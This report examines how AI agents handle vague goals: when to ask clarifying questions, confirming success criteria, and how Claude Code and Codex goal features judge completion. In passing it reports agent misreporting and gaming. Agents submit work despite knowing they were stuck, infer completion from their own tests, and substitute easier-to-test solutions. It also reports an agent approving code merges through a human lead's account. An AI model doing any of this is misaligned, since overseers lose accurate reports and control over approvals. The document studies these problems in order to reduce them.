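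None of these methods adds new information about what the owner wants, so the agent needs outside evidence for that. Automated research has the same difficulty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines nine research systems that run in a closed loop, using their own results to decide what to do next. Only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

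Even a few human-written criteria can help a model judge answers much better. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer 58 per cent of the time with its own rubric and 75 per cent of the time with just two criteria from the human rubric. If no one has written criteria for the task, criteria from similar tasks can help. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote rubrics closer to human ones when they first saw examples for related requests.

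The newsletter owner could name a few people she would keep and a few she would remove. If she would keep a loyal reader who missed last month's issue, the agent's function will fail on that example even if it passes all of the agent's tests. She could also review those tests, but *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that even professionals may approve a wrong one. Her examples will be most useful if she chooses them before seeing the agent's tests.

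## When an agent should ask a question before it starts

An agent that can't tell what "grow our newsletter" means could ask the owner, but a question would take her time and delay the work. Whether to ask therefore depends on how likely the agent is to guess right and how bad a wrong guess would be.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the work is worth 100 to the owner if the agent pursues the right criterion and 20 if it pursues the wrong one. The agent is 60 per cent sure that she wants regular readers. If it goes ahead on that guess, the expected value is

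0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

If it asks and gets a clear answer, the work is worth 100. The question is therefore worth up to 32, and the agent should ask if doing so costs less than that. If the agent is 95 per cent sure, guessing yields 96 and the question is worth up to 4. More generally:

value of asking = chance of guessing wrong × loss from a wrong guess

Suppose work towards the right criterion is worth 100, work towards the wrong one is worth 20, and each question reduces the value of the result by 10. The agent should then ask whenever it is less than 87.5 per cent sure that it has the right criterion. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question, because the answer may make little difference. If work towards the wrong criterion were worth 90, then even at 60 per cent sure the answer would add only 4 on average, which is less than the 10 lost by asking.

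Deciding whether to ask is a simple case of value-of-information theory: a question is worth asking when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory partly to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to agents and lists three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, it delays the work, and too many questions erode trust. The paper doesn't quantify them.

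The agent's confidence also needs to match its accuracy. If it is 95 per cent sure of readings that are right 60 per cent of the time, it will value a question at 4 when it is worth 32.

### Noticing that something is missing

To benefit from asking, an agent has to notice that the instruction is incomplete, choose a question that distinguishes between the likely interpretations, and use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these skills separately. A model rewrote each programming issue in SWE-bench Verified to be vaguer, leaving out details such as error messages. Another model played the user and answered the agent's questions using the full issue.

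To test whether agents notice when a task is vague, researchers gave them either the full or the vague version and recorded whether they asked anything in the first three turns. The researchers used a neutral prompt mentioning that the agent could ask questions and a stronger one stating that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Vague issues where it didn't ask (neutral prompt) | Full issues where it asked (neutral prompt) | Vague issues where it didn't ask (strong prompt) | Full issues where it asked (strong prompt) |
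|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became clearly better at telling the versions apart without also asking more unnecessary questions. The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These results are poor, given how obviously vague the rewritten issues were.

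The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators took 300 database and programming tasks and put three to five gaps in each by removing details, making them ambiguous or contradicting them. Agents could ask a simulated person about any gap. The table shows results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

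| Model | Solved with all details supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2 per cent of the gaps or solved more than 9.4 per cent of the tasks. The share of tasks solved fell so steeply partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of catching each of four gaps would catch all four only 41 per cent of the time. The low share of gaps that agents asked about is therefore better evidence of a problem than the low share of tasks they solved.

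An agent can also notice a gap and still not ask. In 45 per cent of the Claude failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

Vague wording may be harder to notice than missing information. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often confidently made wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail sometimes seemed to make the gap more obvious. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20,160 runs with five recent models and four harnesses. Agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs with complete instructions, 25 per cent when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5 per cent when it was missing.

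Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They assigned each run in which the agent asked a question the same agent's success rate on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 6.6 when it was ambiguous. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers everything the agent needs. "Grow our newsletter" is an ambiguous goal, the kind for which agents' own questions would have helped less.

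How often agents asked questions varied widely with the harness. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. An owner who wants an agent that asks questions should therefore test the harness as well as the model.

Agents rarely asked about unclear constraints. When a constraint was missing, they completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks, but every completed run broke the constraint. This is a harsh test, since the agents had not received the rule they broke. But it suggests that the newsletter owner should write "don't pester people" into her instruction and not count on the agent to ask what it shouldn't do.

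### Choosing the question and using the answer

A question is useful if its answer depends on which reading of the goal the user has in mind. A newsletter owner who wants readers might answer "How quickly do you want to grow?" the same way as one who wants subscribers. The two would answer "Would you be happy with 600 regular readers if the list got shorter?" differently.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, turned this idea into a training reward. A fixed model estimates how likely the correct final answer is with and without the user's reply, and a question gets a higher reward if the reply makes that answer more likely. A separate reward teaches the agent when to ask. In their experiments, models that were only prompted either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

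In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, most models asked reasonable questions when the prompt required them to. After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89 per cent as well as it did with the full issues. Llama 3.1 reached only 54 per cent, partly because it asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but the two obtained nearly the same amount of information by the researchers' measure. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the most common flaw was packing several questions into one.

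An agent may also fail to use the answer it gets. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer and then searched the codebase for them anyway. It solved 52 per cent of the issues where it obtained the locations and 55 per cent of those where it didn't. The two groups contained different issues, so the answers may not have done any harm, but they didn't help much.

Models appear to be worse at noticing that they are missing information than at asking useful questions or benefiting from the answers. Models that rarely ask on their own can often do both when they are required to ask.

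Code-generation systems have asked clarifying questions since at least *ClarifyGPT* (2023), and training models to ask them seems to help. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of typical database problems.

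### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The experiments use tasks with deliberate gaps, so they don't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

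New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Experienced users also more often let it act without approving each step, so they seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
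|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
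| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 per cent of the stops were explicitly about vague requests, although offering a choice between approaches can also reveal what the user wants. Users most often interrupted to supply something Claude lacked or to correct a mistake, and in some of those cases an earlier question might have made the interruption unnecessary.

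Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations. The company also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The figures show that Claude Code asks more when tasks are harder, but they don't measure whether it asks about the right things.

### What developers' rules recommend

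Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, treats a misunderstood task as a safety risk (OpenAI, 2025, version dated 27 October). In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This is close to the calculation above, since it directs questions towards the assumptions that would do harm if they were wrong.

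The rules don't always favour asking. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to ask "when necessary". A later guideline, listed in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is to state assumptions and ask when appropriate. Both wordings leave the model to judge when a question is needed, which is the hard part of the decision.

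### The case against asking

Questions have diminishing returns. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing what the prompt said about the user. For each version of the prompt, they measured how much asking improved the agent's average score for partial progress across 300 runs of tasks that required tools.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in score |
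|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent that treated the user as busy gained about 0.13 points per question. Going from 186 to 266 questions added only about 0.03 points per extra question. A busy owner can therefore reasonably tell her agent that she is busy, though she would lose some of the benefit of its questions.

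The agent can also answer many questions by looking up the information itself. In an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet models explored the codebase first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked about details they could have looked up. The newsletter agent might find that the owner's sponsors pay for each opened email. If this raises its confidence from 60 to 95 per cent that she wants readers, the value of asking her falls from 32 to 4.

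Some gaps only become visible after the agent has started. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without tools for exploring the database, it asked questions about 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will miss many important gaps.

An agent shouldn't wait long to ask about its goal. Gulati and colleagues withheld a piece of information from agents, then supplied it at a fixed point in the work. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents solved 78 per cent of cases if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50 per cent if they learned it three-tenths of the way through, and 40 per cent if they never learned it. These figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model. On a set of programming tasks, learning the goal even nine-tenths of the way through raised the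 success rate from 46 to 71 per cent. On a third set, the timing made no reliable difference.

Asking about the goal early is still safer, because the agent has less work to redo. But agents don't seem to do this. In 300 sessions where they could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

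The hardest case is an owner who doesn't yet know what she wants. Suppose there is only an 80 per cent chance that her answer matches what she would want once she saw the results. For an agent that is 60 per cent sure she wants readers, following her answer yields an expected 84, so the question is worth 16 instead of the 32 it would be worth if her answer were fully reliable. For an agent that is 95 per cent sure, the question is worth nothing, because even if she answered "subscribers", there would still be an 83 per cent chance that she would end up preferring readers. Overriding her answer would be presumptuous, so that agent would do better not to ask.

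The experiments mostly don't capture this problem because their simulated users have the missing information and reply immediately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Even that user sometimes couldn't answer, because DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the issue wouldn't know.

### Stating an assumption or starting with a draft

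An agent can also start work after telling the owner how it interpreted the instruction: "I'm taking 'grow' to mean more regular readers. Tell me if you'd rather have a longer list." She can correct it, but the agent doesn't have to wait for her reply. It can do this even when the principal has forbidden questions, as did the developer who asked an agent 200 times to improve a codebase.

Suppose that when the assumption is wrong, there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner notices and corrects it a quarter of the way through, which leaves the work worth 80. Otherwise it is worth 20, so a wrong assumption yields 50 on average. If a question costs 10 and reading the note costs almost nothing, the options compare as follows:

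| | Agent is 60% sure | Agent is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and say nothing | 68 | 96 |
| State the assumption and start | 80 | 97.5 |
| Ask and wait | 90 | 90 |

The agent should ask when it is 60 per cent sure and state its assumption when it is 95 per cent sure. In this example, saying nothing is never the best choice. Stating the assumption helps only if the owner reads it in time, so the agent should put it at the top of a short message.

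If the owner is unsure what she wants, showing her rough drafts may help her more than only asking a question. The agent could draft one improved issue and a page for a prize draw, publish neither, and ask which is closer to what she had in mind. Suppose interrupting her lowers the expected value by 10, making the drafts lowers it by another 5, and seeing them raises the chance that her answer is right from 80 to 95 per cent. The expected value is then 96 − 15 = 81, compared with 84 − 10 = 74 for the question alone. Comparing two drafts is also less work for her than approving a full list of criteria.

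The first piece of work has to be reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, and gives emailing a customer as an example. A newsletter agent can draft issues and edit sign-up forms without doing much harm, but it can't take back an announcement to 2,000 subscribers. If the agent is still unsure what the owner wants when the announcement is ready, it should ask her before sending.

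## Having the principal confirm the success criteria

An agent can also write down everything it would count as success and have the newsletter owner correct the list before it starts work. This takes her longer than answering a single question, and it helps only if she notices where the list is wrong.

### Drafting criteria and testing them on examples

The agent drafts the criteria and, for each one, describes a result that would pass and a result that would fail. The principal says whether she agrees with these judgments, and the agent rewrites any criterion she disputes. Both keep a copy of the agreed text, and the agent should store its copy outside its compaction summaries.

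As with questions, the most useful examples are those that would pass under one reading of the goal and fail under another. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that finds such examples by generating several candidate programs and several tests and running every test on every program. It first asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly between passing and failing.

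score of a test = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

The test splits the programs into those that pass and those that fail. A score of 1 means that half of the programs are eliminated whichever way the user answers. A score of 0 means that all of them pass or all of them fail, so the test can't separate them.

An agent could apply the rule to four interpretations of "grow our newsletter". The owner starts with 2,000 subscribers, of whom 400 (20 per cent) read regularly. The table shows whether a result would count as success under each interpretation.

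| Possible result | Longer list | More regular readers | More of both | Larger share who read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 subscribers, 500 readers | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| 3,000 subscribers, 400 readers | Yes | No | No | No | 0.33 |
| 3,000 subscribers, 500 readers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.33 |
| 3,000 subscribers, 700 readers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The agent should ask about the first row first. If the owner would be pleased with 1,600 subscribers and 500 readers, she wants either more readers or a larger share, and her answer about the third row shows which. If she would be disappointed, her answer about the second row shows which of the other two interpretations is right. Two answers are enough to identify what she wants, provided it is among the four interpretations.

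### Evidence that confirmation helps

Confirmation appears to help people who know what they want and can judge an example quickly, but its benefit for vague goals is much less clear.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five candidates. One assistant displayed all five. With the other two, the participant first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that contradicted the answers.

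| What the assistant did first | Average correctness | Average time | Reported cognitive load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asked whether each test was right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asked for the right result of each test | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Only the 84 per cent result was significantly better than the 40 per cent result. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced cognitive load, but the differences in time could be due to chance. Some of the benefit may have come from having fewer programs to read, because people who answered the tests correctly had only three or four left.

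Confirmation can also introduce errors. In the study, when a participant misjudged a test, TiCoder discarded the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want users to be able to skip a test. The newsletter owner should likewise be free to answer "I don't know".

They also ran TiCoder on benchmark problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set of 427 problems, a version of GPT-4 solved 67 per cent with its first suggestion before any questions and 82 per cent after one. Four more questions added only about 2 percentage points. Real users make mistakes, so these gains are an upper limit.

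The participants all knew what the program was supposed to do, because the researchers had chosen tasks with a definite answer and explained anything unclear. But the newsletter owner may not have decided what she wants. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a research agenda for turning what users want into checkable specifications, still lists two relevant open problems: going beyond benchmark problems and identifying, with little effort, which points need clarifying.

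### Approving a plan

Many agents ask their users to approve a plan, which is a list of steps. A user could approve "put a sign-up form on every page, then announce a prize draw" without considering what the steps are supposed to achieve. Plan approval is a weak substitute for confirming criteria, and people also don't seem to be very good at approving plans.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and setting alarms. About half could edit the agent's plan before the agent started. Three of the six plans had flaws.

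One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. When people couldn't edit the plan, the agent always failed, yet 80–89 per cent of them had said they trusted it. Editing raised the success rate to only 10–13 per cent. On the alarm-setting task, where the plan was already correct, editing lowered the success rate from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans and did not significantly change the agent's success rate.

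The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a newer model might have handled the double step by itself. But people may well still make the same mistakes, since newer models also write plausible plans.

An approved plan can also make people less careful when they review the agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. Checking the plan only works if the agent followed it.

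Developers who use *spec-driven* tools go further and have the agent write a full specification before any code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and 266 code repositories. Most practitioners found that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team on Reddit reported that the method used two to three times as many tokens as ordinary prompting and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't prove that the code was any better.

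Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from the developer thinking about the goal, whether or not the agent reads the specification. They propose comparing three groups of agents: one that receives the developer's specification, one that doesn't see the specification its developer wrote, and one whose developer doesn't write one. If the first two groups did equally well, the newsletter owner could get much of the benefit just by spending ten minutes writing a specification.

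### Criteria that change as people see results

Even a careful principal may change her mind about the success criteria when she sees results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this in nine professionals who build products on language models. They had a model extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria for good output and wrote automatic checks for them. Participants edited the criteria and marked a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

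Participants kept revising their criteria while they marked outputs. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two people at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People work out the criteria they need for judging outputs partly by doing the judging.

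Two participants marked some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought EvalGen should require everyone to look at at least 20 examples before starting. The study had no comparison group and each session lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether looking at outputs first leads to better criteria or whether the drift would eventually stop. Shankar and colleagues doubt the drift would stop, because the changes depended on what the model happened to produce.

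Drift isn't always an improvement. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. The newsletter owner could similarly relax her target if the agent reaches 520 regular readers and she decides that 500 would have been enough. She is entitled to do that, but she should record the change and her reason for it.

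### How confirmation fails

#### The principal approves without reading

Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. Those who read specifications in full usually worked in organisations where several people reviewed them together. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that developers look less closely at each approval request as the number of requests in a session grows.

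Sometimes no person approves at all. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a study of a financial technology start-up where, for 71 of 263 code merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

A quick approval doesn't prove much, since a short page takes a minute to read. The agent learns more if the owner contradicts what she approved, for example by accepting a target of 3,000 subscribers and then saying that 3,000 subscribers with 400 readers would disappoint her. The agent can find such contradictions early by asking her to judge two possible results instead of asking whether the page looks right. Earlier research cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that people over-rely on AI less when they have to do something before accepting its output. The agent also shouldn't have access to the account that records her approval.

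#### The principal is anchored by the draft

One of TiCoder's tests was to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3. However, participants rejected wrong answers on another task, so they weren't approving everything.

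A weaker hint comes from the study of EvalGen, where participants usually kept the tool's choice of whether to check a criterion with code or with a language model, even in the rare cases where the choice made no sense, such as having a language model count words. But they freely deleted suggested criteria and added their own. Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggestions reflected what they wanted, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that the suggestions had shaped what they wanted.

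To guard against anchoring, the agent can ask the owner to describe one result she would be glad to see before it shows her its draft criteria. If she mentions readers writing back, but the page she later approves doesn't cover replies, the draft has probably led her to leave out something she cares about. The agent shouldn't make her write every criterion from scratch, though, because participants in the TiCoder study did better on average when they judged answers than when they supplied them.

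#### Each side reads the words differently

All nine EvalGen users had a criterion against entities with hashtags. One didn't want the tool to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the hash sign. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for a hash sign in the output and so matched only what the second user wanted.

"Regular reader" could easily cause the same trouble. The owner may mean someone who reads most issues, while the agent counts anyone who has opened one in the past three months. They would then disagree about a subscriber who opened one issue out of twelve, even though they agree on the wording. The agent should therefore ask about borderline cases like this one and write the answer into the definition.

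#### The list covers only what is easy to state

A page of success criteria can be clear and carefully read but still leave out half of what matters. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written rubrics often have this problem. One warning sign is that every line contains a number. A stronger one is that the owner can describe a result that would satisfy every line and still disappoint her, so the agent should ask her to try. For example, she might point out that the agent could reach 600 readers by turning the publication into a gossip column.

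The owner's answer can go on the page without being turned into a number. "I would still be happy to put my name to every issue" is a usable criterion if the page also lists her as its judge. Some EvalGen users said most of the criteria in their own work were similarly fuzzy. They wanted language models to check such criteria but found those checks harder to trust than code, so the owner should read the issues herself for a criterion this important.

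### A one-page criteria sheet

Suppose the newsletter agent's first draft was "Reach 3,000 subscribers". The owner said she would be pleased with 1,600 subscribers and 500 readers, and also with 3,000 subscribers and 500 readers, so she wants more regular readers and doesn't mind what share of the list they make up. After a few corrections, they agree on this:

| Line | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| Goal in the owner's words | "I want more people who actually read it." |
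| Main measure | 600 regular readers by 30 June, up from 400. A regular reader has opened at least three of the last four issues. |
| Must not worsen | Unsubscriptions per issue. Complaints about too many emails. The owner would still put her name to every issue; she decides. |
| Does not count | New subscribers who haven't become regular readers. Extra opens from sending the same issue twice. |
| Agreed examples | Success: 1,700 subscribers, 610 regular readers. Failure: 3,000 subscribers, 400 regular readers. |
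| Date of review | After four more issues, or at once if the sponsors change what they pay for. |

The owner's own words stay at the top because the rest of the page is an interpretation of them. If the measure stops matching her words, the agent should go back to them and ask her. The list's length is deliberately left out of the measures that must not worsen, as the first example makes clear. The review comes after four issues because the agent can't identify a new regular reader until that person has had time to open three. The sheet doesn't stop an agent from looking for loopholes in it, which is a separate problem.

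Abdo and Brom studied a workflow for Claude Code with two features worth copying. First, it interviews the user, one question per message, and records the decision, the alternatives the user rejected, and an observable event that should trigger a review. In the newsletter's case, a note that the owner rejected list length would stop a later agent from proposing it again. Second, another agent checks each document before the user sees it. In the four projects with surviving reports, the first check found a defect serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 documents. The reviewer was a model and the study had no control group, so some of those defects may not have mattered. Still, a quick check by another model could save the owner from correcting an obviously poor draft.

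Principals also depart from what they approved. Abdo and Brom's workflow compared the files that changed with those listed in the approved tasks. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, mostly from requests Abdo and Brom made during the work and from other software on the machine. If the newsletter owner asks for a prize draw in May, the agent should point out that new subscribers don't count towards the target and ask whether she wants to change the sheet. If she does, it should record the old line, the new line and her reason.

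### When one confirmation is enough

The owner can confirm the criteria once if she can already tell a right result from a wrong one and that is unlikely to change while the agent works. She should revisit them if she will only recognise a good result when she sees it, or if the work changes the situation.

| Mandate | When to confirm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove people who opened none of the last three issues" | Once, using a few example subscribers | The examples settle what she means |
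| "Move our archive to the new website" | Once | She can compare it with the old archive |
| "Write a welcome email in our style" | Before the first draft and after it | Style is easier to recognise than to describe |
| "Grow our newsletter" | At the start, after the first results and on agreed dates | The results may change what she wants |
| "Improve this codebase" | At the start and after each batch of changes | Each batch changes what is most worth improving |

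Practitioners already make a similar distinction. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, they mostly wrote specifications for new features and skipped them for small tasks and bugs. Some found that what they wanted kept developing as they built, and a few who had only a vague idea made a prototype first. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, separates "spec-first" work, where roughly speaking a specification is used to start the work, from "spec-anchored" work, where it is also maintained alongside the result. The welcome email needs only a spec-first approach, while the newsletter's growth needs a spec-anchored one.

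A maintained sheet can go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires a user's session to end after 30 minutes. If an agent builds the program with a 60-minute limit, it has departed from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and nobody edits the document, the specification is out of date. An automatic comparison would find the same mismatch in both cases, so a person has to decide whether to correct the program or the specification.

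At each review, the agent should show the owner something she hasn't judged before. After four issues, it could show her a sample of the new regular readers. She may find that most of them write their own newsletters and are looking for ideas, when she had hoped for local customers. She could then add a line to the criteria about who the readers should be. If she wants no changes at two reviews in a row, she can wait longer before the next one.

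## Who decides that the work is finished

Once the newsletter owner and her agent have agreed on a criteria sheet, someone still has to check the work against it, and she won't want to do that every time the agent pauses. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered features that keep an agent working until a model judges that the work is finished. The features differ in which model judges the work and what that model can inspect.

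| | Claude Code `/goal` | Codex `/goal` | Outcomes in Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user writes | A condition | An objective | A task description and a rubric |
| Who judges | A small separate model | The agent that does the work | A separate grader |
| What the judge can inspect | The conversation | Anything the agent can open or run | The product, with the same tools as the agent |
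| Ways to end without success | The judge finds the condition impossible | The agent is stuck, or the budget runs out | The agent runs out of revisions, or the rubric doesn't fit the product |

### Claude Code: a second model reads the conversation

In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition doubles as the instruction, so the agent starts work at once. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens whenever the agent finishes a turn:

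1. The harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. According to VentureBeat, this is Anthropic's Haiku by default.
2. The small model answers "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" and gives a short reason.
3. After "not yet met", the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. Either of the other answers ends the goal.

The small model can't run commands or open files, but it can read the output of commands that the agent ran. If the agent reports that all tests pass but the output shows two failures, the small model can reject the claim. It is less able to check a constraint such as "no other test file is modified", because the conversation may not reveal a violation unless the agent lists the files it changed. It also can't open a passing test to check whether the test is any good.

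This arrangement therefore suits jobs where a command's output shows whether the work is finished, such as moving code to a new interface until everything compiles and the tests pass. A user who doesn't want to rely on what the agent displays can write a *Stop hook*, a script that the harness runs after every turn. The newsletter owner's hook could query the mailing-list service directly.

To limit a run, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The agent reports its progress against the limit, and the judge reads that report. Because the limit is part of the condition, a run that used up its turns without finishing the work could presumably count as "met", so the user should read the judge's reason as well as its verdict.

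### Codex: the agent audits itself

OpenAI added goals to Codex on 30 April 2026. It made them generally available on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026). In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) writes that the feature seems to be mainly two prompts that the harness injects at the end of a turn.

An article on the Chinese developer site CSDN traces the process through the source code. The harness stores the objective in a database, outside the conversation, so compaction can't delete it. When a turn ends and the user hasn't typed anything, the harness starts another turn with a hidden message containing the objective, the remaining budget and instructions for checking whether the work is complete. The cycle repeats until the agent marks the goal "complete" or "blocked", the budget runs out or the user intervenes.

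The instructions for that check have changed. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, describes an early version that forbade the agent to accept "proxy signals" as evidence of completion. Passing tests didn't prove that the agent had met a goal if they left out any part of it. The later version that CSDN reproduces replaces the phrase with a longer audit. The agent must treat completion as unproven, derive a list of requirements from the objective and find evidence for each one, and it can't use a narrow check to support a broad claim. It also must not substitute an "easier-to-test solution" because that solution is more likely to pass. 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, gives an abridged copy with the same main instructions.

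That instruction directly opposes measurability bias, but nothing in the harness enforces it. In CSDN's copy, the tool for ending a goal has a field for status but none for evidence. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* states that a goal shouldn't count as complete just because the model believes it is probably done. Yet according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. The audit may give the model better grounds for that confidence, but the model that did the work still decides whether it is finished. Users can add their own evaluators.

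The self-audit should catch an agent that stops after the first fix or relies on tests that cover half the request. The agent can open the files and run the program again, which Claude Code's judge cannot do. But the audit, like the tests an agent writes for itself, is unlikely to reveal that the agent misread the objective. The Codex user who complained of endless test loops asked for a warning when Codex infers completion from tests it wrote itself. The user also asked for separate entries for tests of parts, tests of the whole and live use.

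The rule for giving up creates another problem for vague goals. The agent may mark a goal "blocked" only after the same obstacle has stopped it for at least three turns in a row, and never merely because the work "would benefit from clarification". This keeps it from quitting at the first difficulty. But if it asks the newsletter owner what she means by "grow" while she is at lunch, its next turn may begin before she answers.

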